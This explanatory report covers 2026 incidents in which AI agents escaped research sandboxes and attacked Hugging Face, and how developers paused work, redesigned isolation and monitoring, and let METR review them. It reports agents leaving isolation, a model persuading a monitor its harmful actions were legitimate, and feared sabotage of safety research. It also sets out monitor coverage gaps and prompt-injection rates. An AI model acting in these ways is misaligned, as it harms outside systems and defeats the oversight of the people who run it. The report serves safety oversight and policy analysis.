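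OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whatever the plans for release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated one level lower, took part in the Hugging Face attack, so a model can do serious harm before this rule applies to it. OpenAI now also requires an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of Astra and similar models, so it treats internal use somewhat like a release to customers.

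### What the companies paused

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed each workload separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

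A separate problem prolonged the slowdown. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability and was pausing internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security standards. By August 18, OpenAI had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework behind these decisions.

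The new rules address the design that failed in July. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for code that a model writes and for any software that could be compromised while handling a model's output. Its network controls are meant to stop an agent that takes over one workload or supporting service from reaching the internet or another internal network. It has also removed potentially vulnerable shared services like the package store. Work with Astra and cybersecurity models must meet the strictest version of these rules.

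Anthropic made similar changes in August. It paused cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, the riskier reinforcement learning environments used to train unreleased models. It also moved high-risk internal evaluations to stronger isolation and had its own unreleased models look for ways to escape.

Anthropic also gave outside testers an evaluation procedure in which each step corresponds to something that went wrong in the summer. Before an evaluation, testers should verify that the sandbox is sealed, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that every task has a solution. Prompts should tell the model not to access the internet instead of claiming that it can't. During the run, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the model leaves its permitted scope.

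| Activity | Pause | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Resumed |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold by August 18 | Restarted on August 28 |
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | From August 7 | Many workloads still paused on August 18 |
| OpenAI: smaller experimental training runs | Not dated | Some still on hold on September 1 |
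| Anthropic: internal cybersecurity evaluations | Brief | Resumed by August 31 |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | After the July incidents | Resumed under the new procedure by August 31 |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Most resumed; some still awaited manual review or a better classifier on August 31 |

The pauses were short, but they show that a developer can stop dangerous work while other work continues, and can require specific improvements before resuming it. Each company wrote its own conditions and judged whether it had met them, so the pauses are not evidence that the improvements were sufficient.

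### When anyone can download the weights

None of these pauses would work on a model whose weights are public. Once people have copies, the developer can't seal the sandbox, choose the tools, ban an account or add a classifier after someone finds a jailbreak. It has to build in any safeguards before publication, mostly by changing what the model has learned.

One option is to remove cyberattack material from the training data. Suppose, as a made-up example, that this cuts a model's score on a hacking test from 90 to 80 per cent, and that the developer's previous model scored 30 per cent. The removal then cancels only about a sixth of the improvement:

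(90 − 80) ÷ (90 − 30) ≈ 17 per cent

The effect in a real case could well be that small, because much of hacking is reading code closely and working out how it can fail. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, and a developer can't remove that skill without ruining the model for programmers. Someone with the weights can also train the model further on the missing material, connect it to any tools and run it without a monitor. Removing the material would probably help most against people who use the model unmodified.

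One advantage of public weights for isolation is that a careful organisation can run the model on its own machines behind an air gap. But each operator decides how much isolation to use, from an air gap to none at all.

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. If the prediction is right, holding such a model back mainly delays misuse. The delay is useful if defenders use it to patch their software, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing.

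### One agent in three settings

A company that uses a model makes the same decision on a smaller scale each time it connects an agent to something new. For example, an online shop with 200,000 customers might want an agent to fix bugs in its ordering software.

The shop starts with its private code repository. It removes any passwords that programmers have left in the files, then gives the agent a copy of the code in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. The agent can ruin its copy without affecting the original. A harmful change could still go live later, so the most important safeguard is a person who reviews the code before release. The review can take a day without reducing safety.

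Then a bug turns up that affects only certain orders, and the agent needs to see those orders in the live customer database. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that can change live data. The shop therefore starts with read-only access. A proxy outside the sandbox holds the database password, hides payment details and returns at most 50 records per task. If the agent has to correct an order, it proposes the change and a person approves it first, because a review the next day would be too late to stop a record from being deleted. The shop also has to check what its AI supplier stores, since any record the agent reads goes to the model in a prompt.

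Finally, the agent needs to search the open internet for documentation. Now strangers can write text that it will read. Suppose it reads 10,000 pages a day, one page in 1,000 contains planted instructions, and the agent obeys one such page in 100:

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1 successful attacks a day

That is one attack every ten days. If the agent still has its database connection, each attack could expose 50 customers' records, or all 200,000 if the shop never set a limit. Limiting the agent to a list of approved websites would help, but attackers may be able to send data out through an approved site, as they could with Claude Cowork.

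A better design uses two agents. One browses from a disposable virtual machine that contains no customer data or passwords. It returns only short, fixed fields, such as a version number, to the agent that works on the database. The attacks continue at the same rate but no longer reach customer records directly. Anthropic warns that this creates a new weakness if the database agent trusts the browsing agent's answers more than it would trust a web page, so the proxy's limits have to stay in place.

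| | Private code repository | Live customer database | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Off, except to the model | The database, through a proxy | Websites, from a separate agent |
| Credentials | None | Held by the proxy | None |
| Permitted actions | Editing a copy of the code | Reading 50 records per task, proposing changes | Reading and downloading, but not posting or logging in |
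| Main safeguard | Human review before code goes live | Approval before each change | A live monitor that can end the session |
| Main remaining danger | A bad change that the reviewer misses | A leak of up to 50 records, or a wrongly approved change | False information, or harm to other people's systems |

The choice of model also matters more in the later settings. If the shop used a model with public weights, it would have to supply its own classifiers and monitor. It could probably manage without them while the agent only edits a copy of the code, but not once the agent reads strangers' web pages.

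## Who checks that the isolation and the safeguards work?

A shop that connects an agent to its customer database can test its own proxy, but it mostly has to rely on what the developer publishes about the model's training, classifiers and monitoring. METR, one of the two research organisations that studied the Hugging Face attack, looked more closely at several developers in 2026, but the developers largely set the terms.

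### What an outside tester needs

An outsider testing isolation first needs to know every route out of the environment, every service that agents share, the software versions, and where the credentials are. The tester can confirm much of this directly by trying connections that should fail. The environments in Anthropic's four incidents were described as having no internet access, but one test connection would have shown that they had it.

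Next, the tester attacks the isolation by telling a capable model to escape within a fixed time, and repeats the exercise whenever the model or the configuration changes. An escape proves that the isolation has a flaw, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it has none, so the tester also has to report how long the model tried and what help it had.

Monitoring is harder to test because the answer is a rate. The tester needs harmful actions that the developer did not use to tune the monitor, and enough of them. To measure a catch rate of about 83 per cent to within 5 percentage points either way, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, takes roughly

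1.96² × 0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 217

independent test actions. The tester also needs a large sample of ordinary work to count false alarms, and has to know how much of the agents' activity the monitor covers. In a pilot test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, METR estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of the agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). If harmful actions were spread evenly over that traffic, a monitor that caught 83 per cent of what it saw would catch only 62 to 78 per cent of the total. METR also found several weaknesses in the system. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked.

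Finally, the tester needs the developer's record of failures, including those it never announced. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. During those months, an accurate description of how the classifier was supposed to work would not have revealed the problem.

A public description of safeguards is weak evidence, mainly because it covers their design, and most failures in this field have been in operation. Descriptions are also often too vague to test. Anthropic reports, for example, that its new live monitors "reliably" catch the behaviours from its incidents, but an outsider can't assess that without the number of trials and false alarms. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI, argues that companies' claims about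 loss of control are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore wants investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the investigators as well as the companies.

Publishing a full list of what a monitor misses would help attackers, and rivals could copy published details of how a company trains its models. Letting reviewers see this information confidentially and publish their conclusions avoids both problems, but readers then have to trust the reviewers.

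### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It claims that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that their known misalignment would do little harm, and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour. It also claims that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from very low in its previous report.

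METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on October 20. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July 15. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk.

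*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes METR's reasons in detail. One was that Anthropic's test of covert abilities was a poor guide to whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring, partly because the test didn't cover a model that persuades the monitor its harmful actions are legitimate. Real incidents later showed that this can happen. Some incidents also looked like the kind of misalignment that Anthropic had called unlikely, in which a model generally behaves well but behaves badly in circumstances that nobody tested. METR therefore doubted the whole argument for expecting such cases to be rare.

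The public can't examine the other main reason. The internal version of the report contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that models were more likely to be able to sabotage safety research in two of the ways Anthropic had considered. METR urged Anthropic to publish four of the passages it had removed. It also recommended attacking the monitoring system from end to end, and adding to the list of dangers the possibility that AI could corrupt the company's safety decisions.

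Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. Its comments led METR only to clarify some wording and improve an experiment's method. In the risk report's list of limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful than it expects.

If METR is right that limited ability kept the risk low, that reassurance lasts only until a more capable model arrives, whereas a tested barrier or monitor could keep some of its value. However, the review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so their doubts about the monitoring come from examples Anthropic selected, not from their own tests.

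### The terms of access

| | OpenAI: Hugging Face attack | Anthropic: August risk report | Anthropic: embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Three, on site for six days | Three reviewers | Six METR staff |
| Material | Transcripts and other data that OpenAI supplied | The internal report | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team can use |
| Control over publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Anthropic could block the review or cut any part | Anthropic can remove some kinds of information but can't block publication |

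OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice, once to answer questions about how it had compiled the data and once to provide a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to thirty direct quotations, so METR paraphrased others. METR did not see OpenAI's account before OpenAI published it.

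Anthropic signed a broader agreement with METR for its four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The work was to last eight weeks at first and could be extended by mutual agreement. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

Anthropic announced the embedded team, a separate arrangement, on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has company equipment, office space and access to internal systems. It normally can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic has the final say on whether a passage contains information it may remove, though METR can tell readers what access it had. The company has also defined two lower levels of access, and at the lowest an evaluator needs Anthropic's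 approval to publish.

Giving reviewers more access does not guarantee that the public sees more. In November METR published two reports on AI research and development at Anthropic, after the company had shared extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated R&D was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose the removal and share its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check how well the evidence supports them. A report on monitoring might need fewer cuts, because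 a monitor's miss rate reveals less about how to build a better model.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The October review is some evidence against the suspicion that METR would only flatter Anthropic, but the objection about authority still holds. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work inside the largest banks, but a bank can't ask those officials to leave.

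Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no shares in the company and doesn't depend on it financially, but it is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled or government fund and is paying Accenture directly because neither exists yet.

### Finding the cause

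After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that companies keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. Investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether the agents deceived anyone. They would also look for the cause, such as a training task that had rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fix would remove that cause.

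Investigators need more than transcripts. METR wants them to be able to run the models themselves, recreate the situation, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. The most thorough test would be to retrain a model without some of the suspect data and see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts sooner. There would be many incidents to investigate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had already documented 44 before the summer.

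Civil aviation investigators don't need an invitation. Under international standards (Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention), the country where an aircraft crashes must normally open an investigation, and its investigators get unrestricted access to the wreckage and flight recorders. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency separate from the aviation regulator, can subpoena records and witnesses. It relies on the expertise of airlines and manufacturers to help establish the facts, but they don't approve its conclusions. Some evidence still stays private. For example, the NTSB may not release cockpit voice recordings, although it publishes transcripts of the relevant parts. Congress made that rule, whereas OpenAI itself decided how much of its agents' reasoning METR could quote.

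The comparison with aviation has one large weakness, because everyone can see that an aircraft has crashed, but the only trace of an AI incident may be in the developer's own logs. An AI investigation board would therefore need developers to keep good records and report what they find.

### What the law requires

The main European text is the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

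| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect model weights from outsiders, insiders and the model itself | Publish how the company secures unreleased weights |
| Internal use | Assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Publish how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments |
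| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Outside assessment | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Publish how the company uses outside assessors |

Neither the Code nor SB 53 gives isolation priority over safeguards. The Code lists sandboxes among its security measures, and input and output filters, monitoring and staged access among its safety measures, but developers can choose other measures that are equally effective. SB 53 leaves the choice almost entirely to the developer, which must publish its approach and follow it. The security provisions in both focus on preventing theft of the model weights. The Hugging Face attack involved no stolen weights, and a company could meet these provisions while still running an agent in a sandbox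 with a route to someone else's systems.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A break-in at another company that injured nobody would often fall outside it. The Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits such an event better. But the AI Act regulates models that companies put on the market, so it is less clear whether it applies to a prototype nobody means to sell.

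A law that holds a company to its own promises requires only what the company has promised. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Calvin also objected to a draft bill from Anthropic that would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules.

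### Pledges and liability

Voluntary pledges require less. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies including Anthropic promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the pledge sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so it would be hard to show that any signer had broken it.

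Kapoor and Narayanan instead propose making developers liable for what their agents do. Developers would choose their own mixture of isolation and safeguards and pay if it failed. Under a negligence rule, a company like Hugging Face would have to show that the developer had been careless, which would require network settings and monitoring logs that only the developer has. Under strict liability, the company would have to show only that the developer's agent did the damage.

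Even then, the victim has to discover who was responsible. If a break-in does damage *D* and the victim has a chance *q* of tracing it to the developer, the developer can expect to pay only *q* × *D*. To make it face the full cost, a court would have to award

*D* ÷ *q*

so if victims traced one break-in in four, a $1 million loss would call for a $4 million award. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached about its July disclosures had noticed anything, which suggests that *q* can be very low when a developer stays silent.

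Liability could also discourage developers from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and under strict liability each discovery might have brought a claim. A legal duty to search and report, with much heavier penalties for concealment than for the incident itself, would reduce the temptation not to look. US law partly addresses this problem in aviation by barring the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue, but they must prove their case with other evidence.
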